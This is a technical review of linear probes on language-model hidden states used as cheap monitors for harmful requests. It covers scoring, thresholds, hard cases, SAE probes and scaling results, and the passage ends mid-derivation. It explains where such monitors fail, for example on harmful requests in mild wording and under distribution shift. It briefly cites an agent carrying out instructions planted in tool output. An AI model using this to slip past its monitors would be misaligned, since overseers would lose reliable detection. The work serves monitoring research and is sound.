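# Linear probes on language model hidden states: accuracy on easy and hard cases, and their use as cheap first-stage monitors

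## What a linear probe is, how it is scored and what makes an input easy or hard

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from numbers that a language model computes while processing that text. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Because the language model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, which appeals to companies that want to screen every request their systems receive. The usual alternative is an LLM monitor, a separate language model that classifies the text, but running one on all traffic costs far more.

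A probe often does about as well as the more compute-intensive classifier on clear-cut inputs, but it does much worse on others. An average over a whole test set can hide this gap.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in a layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. An attention block adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately and adds its own output. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based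 Language Models* (2024), the vector for token i after layer l is

h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l

where a is the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward network. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Many researchers call it an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

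Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, computes 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token prompt, each 4,096 numbers long, and a probe can be built on any of them. Attention only reaches backwards, so a hidden state can reflect only its own token and those before it. In "how do I shoot a bride at dusk with a 50mm lens", the hidden states for "shoot" contain nothing about the lens. The hidden states for the last few tokens can contain information about the whole question, which is one reason to build a probe on them.

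### Building a probe

The method came out of research on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) at each layer of a network and compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many points. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces similar work on language to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

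To build a probe for harmful requests, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran 450 prompts labelled "safe" or "unsafe" through a language model and recorded the hidden states. The next step, pooling, combines the vectors of many tokens into one vector for the whole text. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens, whereas Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, averaged over all of them. A more elaborate variant, the attention probe, learns from the training data how much weight to give each token.

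Tsatsos then standardised the pooled vectors: from each coordinate he subtracted its average over the training prompts, and he divided the result by its standard deviation. Without this step a coordinate could dominate merely because its values are large. The last step was logistic regression, which looks for the weights w and the offset b that bring the predicted probability

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

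as close as possible to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Here h is the pooled vector. As Alain and Bengio point out, this is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is merely the best in its neighbourhood.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), with weights w = (2, −1) and offset b = −0.5. The score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe's estimated probability of harm is 88%. The hidden state (2.5, 2.5) also scores 2, because it differs from the first only in a direction at right angles to w. Nothing the language model encodes at right angles to w affects the score. The boundary between inputs classified as harmful and harmless is therefore a flat surface, which is crude but often accurate enough in practice.

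An even simpler method skips the regression and sets w to the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Tsatsos used this difference of class means to pick a layer. He sorted his prompts into eight groups by type and set one aside for the final test. For every layer, he computed the direction on six of the remaining seven groups and scored it on the seventh, repeating this until each of the seven had been scored once. He then kept the layer with the best average score. Choosing the layer on the test prompts would have made the result look better than it was. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which group he set aside for the final test.

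An accurate probe shows that a property correlates with the hidden states, but Belinkov stresses that it does not show that the language model uses the property. This may not matter to someone who only wants correct alarms. However, because a probe relies on correlation, it can also succeed by tracking something that merely accompanies harm in the training data.

### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

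The monitor flags an input when its score s is above a threshold. For logistic regression, the default threshold is s = 0, where the estimated probability is one half, but an operator can change it. Recall is the share of positive examples that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR at every threshold. This equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common positives are, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, uses it to compare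 models that make errors at different rates.

For an operator, though, it matters how common positives are. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a service handles a million a day. A monitor with 83% recall at a 1% FPR catches 830 of the 1,000 harmful requests but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 8% of its alarms are correct. At a 10% FPR there would be about 100,000 false alarms a day, so most of the ROC curve that AUROC summarizes covers thresholds that nobody would use here. Some evaluations therefore report recall at a fixed FPR, often 1%, which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) recommends for high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly.

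A simple model shows how far apart the two measures can be. Assume that the scores of negative examples follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), that those of positive examples follow another with the same spread, and that the two averages lie d′ spreads apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also Gaussian, with mean d′ and spread √2 in the same units. The chance that this difference exceeds zero is

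AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a 1% FPR the threshold must sit 2.33 spreads above the negative average, which leaves a recall of Φ(d′ − 2.33). For a 5% FPR the 2.33 becomes 1.64.

| AUROC | d′ | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 32% | 13% |
| 0.92 | 1.99 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% |

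Two probes with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 can differ widely in how many positives they miss. At a 1% false positive rate, the first misses nearly two thirds of the positives and the second misses a sixth.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the departure matters most in the extreme tail, where strict thresholds sit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured monitors that combined hidden states with features of the visible text. A monitor for high-stakes inputs reached an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of positives at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, where the Gaussian formula predicts about 78%. Another monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, had an AUROC of 0.935 and detected 72%, slightly more than the 69% the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a guide to the size of the problem, but a poor substitute for measuring recall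 directly.

One of Gao's tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the output of an AI agent's tools. A probe on averaged hidden states had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts at a task. But when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Each case consisted of ten attempts, so this limit is much stricter than a 5% limit per attempt. If every harmless attempt had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, about 40% of cases with ten harmless attempts would contain at least one. Gao considers the test too small to settle much, because he had required 40 positive cases in advance. Still, it shows that a false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per message, per attempt or per conversation.

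Strict thresholds are also hard to estimate. With 100 negative examples, a 1% FPR depends on a single example. According to Gao, certifying a threshold with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent negatives for a 5% FPR, and the same formula gives 299 for 1%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) deals with the noise by computing the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 10% FPR, so the result covers the useful range and does not depend on a single threshold.

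### The margin, and four ways to be hard

An example's margin is the distance of its score from the threshold. In the two-number example, the score was 2 and the threshold 0, so the margin is 2. Dividing by the length of w, here √5, gives the geometric distance to the boundary, about 0.9. People often treat the margin as a measure of confidence. Oldfield and colleagues built a monitor on this idea. It uses the linear probe's classification when the estimated probability is close to 0 or 1 and applies more computation only to the inputs in between.

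An easy case is an input with an undisputed label whose hidden state lies well on the correct side of the boundary. Inputs can be hard for different reasons, only some of which show up as a small margin.

Some inputs are hard because people disagree about the label, for example on whether a question about lock-picking is harmful. If 60% of labellers would call a type of request harmful, and the training labels reflect that split, the best-fitting probability for such requests is 0.6. The corresponding score (the log-odds) is about 0.4, very near the boundary at 0. No classifier can do well on these requests, because either answer will contradict at least 40% of the labels.

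Scores also gather near the boundary when the hidden states barely encode the property. In the Gaussian model, d′ is then close to zero and the two bell curves overlap almost completely. With balanced classes and a penalty on large weights, logistic regression learns small weights and gives probabilities near one half. In *PoolBench* (2026), a comparison of pooling methods, both linear probes and small neural networks stayed near chance on the hard concepts. Linear probes can also do poorly when the property is present but not encoded along a straight line. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, probes predicted, before a model began its answer, whether its answer would be correct. For one reasoning model, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76, so the hidden states contained some information that the linear probe missed.

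Misleading wording is more dangerous, because it can put an input far on the wrong side of the probe's decision boundary. Logistic regression will use any direction that separates the training examples, so if most harmful prompts in the training set contain alarming words, that direction will partly track alarming words. A photographer's request for help shooting a bride at dusk may then get a high score, and a harmful request in mild, clinical language may get a low one. Tsatsos applied his probes at their default threshold to 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but are benign. Depending on the model, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Some of those errors may be disagreements over labels, since Tsatsos notes that the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process and are not an independent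 ground truth.

The remaining difficulty is distribution shift, where the input differs in kind from the training data. The formula w·h + b gives a score for any vector, and the score keeps growing as the vector moves further along w, even where there were no training examples. An unfamiliar input can therefore fall near the boundary or far from it on either side. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one probe direction reached an AUROC of 0.93 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but fell below 0.5 on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing because negatives tend to score higher than positives.

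Shift can also make a threshold unreliable while leaving the ranking partly intact. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in his training collection. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores overall. Oldfield and colleagues may show a milder version of this problem. They took about 87,000 prompts from a safety dataset, held back a fifth and trained probes on the rest. They report the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Across four language models, their linear probes scored 95% to 98% on the held-back fifth and 83% to 88% on the dataset's separate test set. F1 also varies with the share of harmful prompts, so shift may not explain the whole drop.

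A probe's confident mistakes are worse than its low-margin ones in a system that sends only low-margin inputs to a second, more compute-intensive classifier, because the confident mistakes never reach that classifier.

### How an average hides the hard cases

Suppose 90% of the inputs in a test set are easy, with d′ = 4, and 10% are hard, with d′ = 0.5. Scores have the same standard deviation in both groups, and the threshold lies midway between the class averages in each group. Each class average is then d′/2 standard deviations from the threshold, so accuracy is Φ(d′/2). This is about 98% on the easy inputs and 60% on the hard ones, where chance is 50%. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 94%.

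The probe is close to useless on a tenth of its inputs, and this tenth produces two thirds of the errors, but neither fact is visible in the overall accuracy of 94%. A classifier that raised accuracy on the hard inputs from 60% to 80% would add only two points to overall accuracy. The assumption that d′ = 0.5 is also generous for misleading wording. If alarming but benign prompts score higher on average than harmful ones in mild language, d′ is negative and accuracy on the hard group drops below 50%.

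When the operator can accept few false alarms, hard inputs also reduce recall on the easy positives. To bring the overall FPR in this example down to 1%, the threshold has to rise to about 1.1 spreads above the midpoint, where hard negatives still cause roughly nine in ten of the false alarms. At that threshold, recall is about 20% on the hard positives and 82% on the easy positives. If the test set had contained only easy inputs, a lower threshold would have been enough to keep the FPR at 1%, and recall would have been 95%.

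## Logistic regression against more elaborate classifiers on more than a hundred datasets

When a simple probe fails on hard inputs, an obvious remedy is a more elaborate classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried several on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Each dataset pairs texts with answers to one yes-or-no question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others need knowledge or judgement, such as whether a place in New York City is in Manhattan, or whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page.

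They ran every text through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and recorded the hidden state of the last token after layer 20, where the probes worked best. On up to 1,024 labelled examples per dataset they then trained five kinds of classifier:

- logistic regression with a penalty on large weights
- PCA regression, which compresses the hidden state to its main directions of variation before fitting a logistic regression
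- k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the training examples with the most similar hidden states
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network, here with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units

The last three can produce curved or jagged boundaries. Each method was tried with ten settings, and one was chosen using validation data. Logistic regression still had the highest AUROC on the test examples more often than any other method.

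### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

The main alternative to logistic regression was a probe that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that learns to convert each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero, and to reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a mention of a living room.

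If so, a probe could use only the few relevant latents, which should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues averaged each latent over the positive examples and over the negative ones, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

To test whether adding SAE probes helped, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. They ran the simulation once with the five ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. In the second run, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than in the first.

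SAE probes did no better in the harder conditions where they had seemed promising. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, and in another test varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this corrupts the validation data too, they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, and logistic regression did better on average. They repeated all three tests on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage for SAE probes.

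To test distribution shift, the researchers trained probes on eight ordinary datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example with the text translated or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression usually performed better on the altered versions. The living-room dataset shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent, which an automatic labelling system described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. It responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French translation, so it was much narrower than its description suggested.

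### How a weak baseline can mislead

These results seemed to contradict Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Pooling may partly explain the discrepancy. The Anthropic team took each latent's largest value across all tokens in the text, and pooled the raw hidden states the same way for comparison.

Taking the maximum over tokens makes sense for latents, because a high value on any token suggests that the concept occurs in the text. It makes much less sense for raw hidden states, where a concept usually corresponds to a direction that mixes many coordinates. If one token has the hidden state (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (1, 1), which matches neither token's hidden state.

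Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the raw hidden states a more suitable form of pooling. Their attention probe learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ_t α_t (v·h_t), with α_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

where h_t is the hidden state of token t. The vector v determines what counts as evidence, and q determines which tokens receive most weight.

On a random subset of the datasets, SAE probes on the last token beat the ordinary methods 2.2% of the time. Pooled SAE probes beat last-token logistic regression 19.6% of the time, but the SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the subset as 60 datasets but tabulate 46, and the percentages correspond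 to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, reached a more favourable view of SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They built probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Pooled SAE probes generally outperformed a plain probe on the last token, though not on film reviews when labels were few. They recommend SAE probes to teams that have the resources to train an SAE but cannot spare extra computation on every input. They did not test an attention probe, so pooling may again explain some of the difference. In two of their four tests of distribution shift, SAE probes generalised worse than plain probes with similar accuracy on familiar data.

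Adding a question to the passage helped more when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", ran GPT-4o on the combined text and probed the last token, where the hidden state can reflect both the question and the passage. This "prompted probing" needed the fewest labels and usually generalised at least as well as the plain probe. However, GPT-4o has to process the passage again, which adds computation that the plain probe avoids. Combining a prompted probe with GPT-4o's own yes-or-no answer was not substantially better than using the better of the two alone.

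### Most of the differences are on the hard tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared nine methods on 46 datasets, using different forms of logistic regression, SAE probe and attention probe. Logistic regression on the last token had a mean AUROC of 0.93, but it scored 0.99 or higher on 21 datasets and below 0.8 on seven. The table gives examples, along with the best score among the nine methods.

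| Task | Logistic regression, last token | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clickbait headline | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spam text message | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Answer to a physical commonsense question is right | 0.885 | 0.903 |
| Happy tweet | 0.787 | 0.853 |
| New York place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 |
| Historical figure is a politician | 0.750 | 0.760 |
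| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| Sad tweet | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| Answer to a general commonsense question is right | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Medical text is about digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 |

On nine of the 46 datasets, every method scored at least 0.98, so these datasets cannot be used to tell which probe is better. On the seven hardest, the best method improved on last-token logistic regression by 0.01 to 0.09. These gains are useful, but none of the seven became easy.

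Some of the hard tasks may have no clean answer, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a tweet is sad. Labels can also be wrong, so some of the errors counted against a probe are correct answers. Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, a set of linguists' example sentences labeled for grammaticality. A logistic regression trained on these labels flagged sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA lists as grammatical. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority answer differed from the official label on 25%. An earlier check with human judges had found 13% disagreement, so the language models probably made some mistakes.

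A high score can be just as misleading. Logistic regression scored 0.975 at telling human writing from ChatGPT text, but the ChatGPT texts usually end in a full stop, while the human ones more often end in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the same classifier on ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. On two news-topic datasets where logistic regression scored 1.000, a single SAE latent that appeared to track only text length scored about 0.99. Some tasks are therefore easy because of accidental patterns in the dataset. Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline is one way to catch this.

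### The language model has already done the non-linear work

Even allowing for these flaws in the data, logistic regression competes surprisingly well with classifiers that can learn curved boundaries. One reason is that the language model has already done a lot of non-linear computation to produce the hidden states.

A film-review classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word cannot handle both "not good" and "not bad", because "not" would have to lower the score in one phrase and raise it in the other. A language model can combine "not" with the next word and encode the resulting opinion, favourable or unfavourable, as a direction in its hidden state, so a linear probe only has to find that direction.

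The way language models produce text encourages such directions. A model computes the score for each possible next token linearly from the final hidden state, apart from a rescaling of that state, so whatever separates likely from unlikely tokens must be linearly available by then. This is not guaranteed for every property an operator might care about, or for earlier layers.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested what happens when the assumption holds perfectly. The researchers generated artificial hidden states of 768 numbers by adding up directions from a set of 16,384, each of which stood for one feature. About 34 features were active at a time. With far more features than dimensions, the directions overlapped and interfered with one another. Some features also tended to occur together, and some could occur only when a broader "parent" feature did, as "golden retriever"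 implies "dog".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew exactly which features were present, which is not possible with a real language model. Logistic regression detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The comparison is not quite even, because logistic regression learned from labels while the SAEs had none, and each SAE had fewer latents than there were features. It also provides little evidence about nonlinear properties, since every feature was linear by design. But SAE probes can do worse than logistic regression even when concepts correspond to directions, so their poor results on real models do not prove that those models encode concepts in some other way.

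The logistic regression probes had an average AUROC of 0.9999, but at their chosen thresholds they missed about 3% of the cases in which a feature was present.

### When a linear probe is the best possible classifier

There is also a statistical reason why a flat boundary can be hard to beat. Suppose that the hidden states of positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁, and those of negative examples follow one with mean μ₀. Suppose too that both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The best classifier compares how probable a hidden state h is under each distribution. The logarithm of the ratio is

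log p(h | 1)/p(h | 0) = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀)

Multiplying out the brackets gives −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h from the first term and +½hᵀΣ⁻¹h from the second. These cancel, which leaves

log p(h | 1)/p(h | 0) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

This has the form w·h + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). If positives and negatives are not equally common, b also includes the logarithm of their ratio. No curved boundary can do better under these assumptions, however much data there is.

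The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which hidden states vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The best weights are then (1, 1/9), which give a d′ of 1.05 and an AUROC of 0.77. The simpler method of using the difference of the means, (1, 1), weights both coordinates equally and gives a d′ of only 0.63 and an AUROC of 0.67.

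If the two classes have different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₀, the squared terms no longer cancel. The log-ratio becomes

−½hᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)h + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)ᵀh + constant

where the constant now includes −½ log(|Σ₁|/|Σ₀|). The boundary is curved, and the cost of ignoring the curve depends on how the classes differ. If their means are far apart, a linear probe may lose little. If their means are identical and only the spread differs, a linear probe does no better than chance, although a curved boundary could still separate them.

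Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian. Logistic regression does not require them to be, because it fits w and b directly and needs only the log-odds to be roughly linear. It also avoids estimating Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries at a width of 4,096.

### Fewer parameters to fit

A curved boundary also requires more parameters. At a width of 4,096, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and one offset, or 4,097 parameters. A neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units has 1,049,089 parameters, about 256 times as many (4,096 × 256 input weights, 256 output weights and 257 offsets). Even the smallest network that Kantamneni and colleagues considered, with a single hidden layer of 16 units, would have about 65,600 at this width.

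With a few hundred labels, a large network can find many boundaries that fit the training examples equally well but classify new ones differently. Penalizing large weights and stopping training early both help to choose between these boundaries, but neither adds information about the property itself. If the true boundary is nearly flat, the network's extra flexibility makes errors on new examples more likely and brings little benefit.

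A linear probe can have this problem too. Suppose we label any 1,000 hidden states by coin toss. A probe reproduces the labels perfectly if it satisfies 1,000 equations of the form w·h_i + b = y_i, where y_i is +1 or −1. It has 4,097 unknowns, so a solution always exists unless some of the hidden states are redundant, for instance because two texts are identical. The same is true for any number of examples up to 4,097.

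Perfect accuracy on a small training set therefore does not show what the hidden states encode. Very small validation sets have a similar weakness. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained on only a few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so their procedure chose SAE probes most often when labels were scarcest.

The standard check for memorisation is to test a probe on held-out examples, and all the AUROCs in the table come from such examples. A probe can still do well on them by memorising something that recurs, such as individual words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed "control tasks" to deal with this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can do well on held-out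 examples of this task only by memorising individual words. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to be more selective than neural networks, which could learn the random labels more easily.

Belinkov cautions that a language model may not use the property a probe predicts. This applies even to a selective probe with high held-out accuracy. To test whether the model uses the property, a researcher would have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

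### How labels and model size change the choice

Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 examples, so their results don't show whether a larger probe would beat logistic regression with more data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on up to a million examples. They first had to build harder datasets, because a linear probe scored almost perfectly on several public ones with only 32 labels.

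Their six datasets consist of pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the general topic. One harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and its harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Other pairs contrast a true statement with a false one, or show the same content with a policy it violates and one it does not.

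Wu and Wei compared two probes on 20 models from five families. One was a logistic regression on the last token at a single layer. The other, developed earlier by Anthropic researchers, uses every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights, one per dimension of the hidden state, and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

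They measured error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on true and false statements fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 on the largest, with 72 billion. The decline closely follows

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the size of the language model in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model cuts the error by about 14%. With fewer labels, the error is higher:

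E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400/(3,400 + D√N)

D is the number of labels. The formula gives 0.5, equivalent to random guessing, when there are no labels, and approaches E(N) as D grows. The table converts the formula's predictions back into AUROC.

| Size of language model | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
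| 72 billion | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The formula typically misses the measured values by about 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst, so individual entries are approximate, but the pattern is clear. According to the formula, a probe trained on 1,000 labels from the largest model does about as well as one trained on a million from the smallest. This fits the idea that a probe's accuracy depends mostly on the language model, because larger models encode the difference between true and false statements in a form that is easier for a probe to find. It also means that an input can be hard for a probe on one model and easy for the same kind of probe on another.

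Similar formulas held for the other tasks, model families and probe type, but with different constants, so a team would need to fit the constants to its own data. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas mainly to base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. The last-token probe had lower error on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base versions at every size.

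Which probe was better also depended on the number of labels. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with fewer than about 9,100 labels, the last-token probe had the lower error on true and false statements. With more labels, the all-layer probe did. Formulas fitted to the smaller models had predicted a crossover at 9,300.

That crossover does not apply everywhere. Wu and Wei drew 200 random combinations of model and number of labels across all six datasets. Using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above that gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of its error, in 68% of the combinations. Always using the all-layer probe did so in 61%, and following the fitted formulas did so in 82%. When following the formulas led to the worse probe, AUROC was only 0.006 lower on average.

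## Seventeen properties of text, and whether a more complex probe rescues the hard ones

On the hardest of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the best of nine methods improved only modestly on logistic regression. Either the probes were too simple for these tasks, or the hidden states did not contain the answer. *PoolBench*, a preprint by the independent researcher Ayushi Agarwal, bears on this question because it compares a linear probe with a small neural network on 17 properties of text, ranging from very easy to apparently impossible.

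Agarwal took passages, usually 300 to 500 tokens long, from 20 public datasets. Most properties had about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. Some properties concern style, such as academic tone, and others concern sentence structure, such as whether a passage uses causal connectives like "because". Agarwal ran the passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, another open model of similar size, and pooled the hidden states in 19 ways. For each combination, Agarwal trained a probe on four fifths of the passages and used it to score the remaining fifth, repeating this until every passage had a score.

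Six of the seventeen properties had near-perfect scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of at least 0.999 for academic tone, bureaucratic language, code documentation and posts about depression. Six more properties had averages between 0.70 and 0.90, and the last five scored about 0.4, which *PoolBench* describes as near chance.

The paper also reports that every pooling rule exceeded 0.90 on the easiest six, but its appendix contradicts this. Using only the first token necessarily gave about 0.5, because that token is the same marker in every passage and cannot attend to later tokens. A rule that gives common words less weight reached only 0.52 to 0.61 on the same four properties. Most of the other rules exceeded 0.90.

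### Easy and hard properties had different kinds of negatives

Agarwal made the negative examples in two different ways, and which way was used closely matches whether a property was easy or hard. The results therefore may not mean that language models encode style clearly and sentence structure poorly.

| How the negatives were made | Near the ceiling | Middle group | About 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
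| Rewritten copies of the positive passages | none | conditionality, frustration | causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality, negation density |
| Separate passages | academic tone, bureaucratic language, code documentation, depression, narrative, planning | deference, film-review sentiment, numerical precision, toxicity | none |

For bureaucratic language, the positives were summaries and texts of US bills and the negatives were Yelp reviews. For academic tone, the positives were abstracts of scientific papers and the negatives were Reddit posts. A probe can separate these by topic, vocabulary or formatting without detecting the intended property. Using different sources for positives and negatives encourages probes to rely on the source, because the source then predicts the label perfectly, although *PoolBench* presents it as a way to prevent this.

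For causation, by contrast, each negative was a copy of a positive passage with the causal connectives removed, so the two shared a topic, an author and nearly all their words. This is a much fairer test of whether a probe detects causation, but also a much harder one, so the scores for causation and academic tone are not comparable.

The way the negatives were made does not fully predict how hard a property is to detect. Planning was the easiest property, with an average of 0.96, although its positives and negatives came from the same three sources. However, Agarwal excluded negatives that contained planning keywords, so a probe could still separate the classes by vocabulary. Frustration is a better counterexample, because its negatives were rewritten copies and most pooling rules still scored about 0.87 on Llama-3.1-8B. Softening an angry review may change more of the text than deleting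 a "because", which could explain the high score.

Another experiment is consistent with the suspicion that some probes tracked the text's source. Agarwal added each property's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote, which should produce more of the property if the model uses that direction. For most properties, the measured change was within 0.05 of zero. Adding a direction that separates legislation from restaurant reviews might well have this little effect, though such interventions can fail for other reasons.

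### Why a score of 0.4 is not chance

The five hardest properties had an average AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.41 (the paper gives no figure for negation density). If a probe scored 700 positives and 700 negatives at random, its AUROC would fall between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. An AUROC of 0.39 therefore means the probe systematically ranks negatives above positives, which a total lack of information would not explain.

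Rewritten copies can produce this pattern if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the fifth held back for testing. The probe learns to treat the topic and wording of the training copy as positive, so it gives a high score to the nearly identical test copy, which is labelled negative.

The effect is easy to calculate for a probe that uses the difference of class means. (*PoolBench* describes its probe as logistic regression, but the averages in its main results are identical to those it lists for the difference of means.) Write the positive copy of a passage as t + d/2 and the negative copy as t − d/2. Here t is what the two copies share, measured from the average passage, and d is the difference made by rewriting, which we assume is the same for every passage. If both copies are in the training data, t cancels out of w. If only the positive copy is there, w keeps a leftover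 t/n, where n is the number of training passages per class. The score of the held-out negative copy is then, on average,

w·(t − d/2) ≈ |t|²/n − |d|²/2

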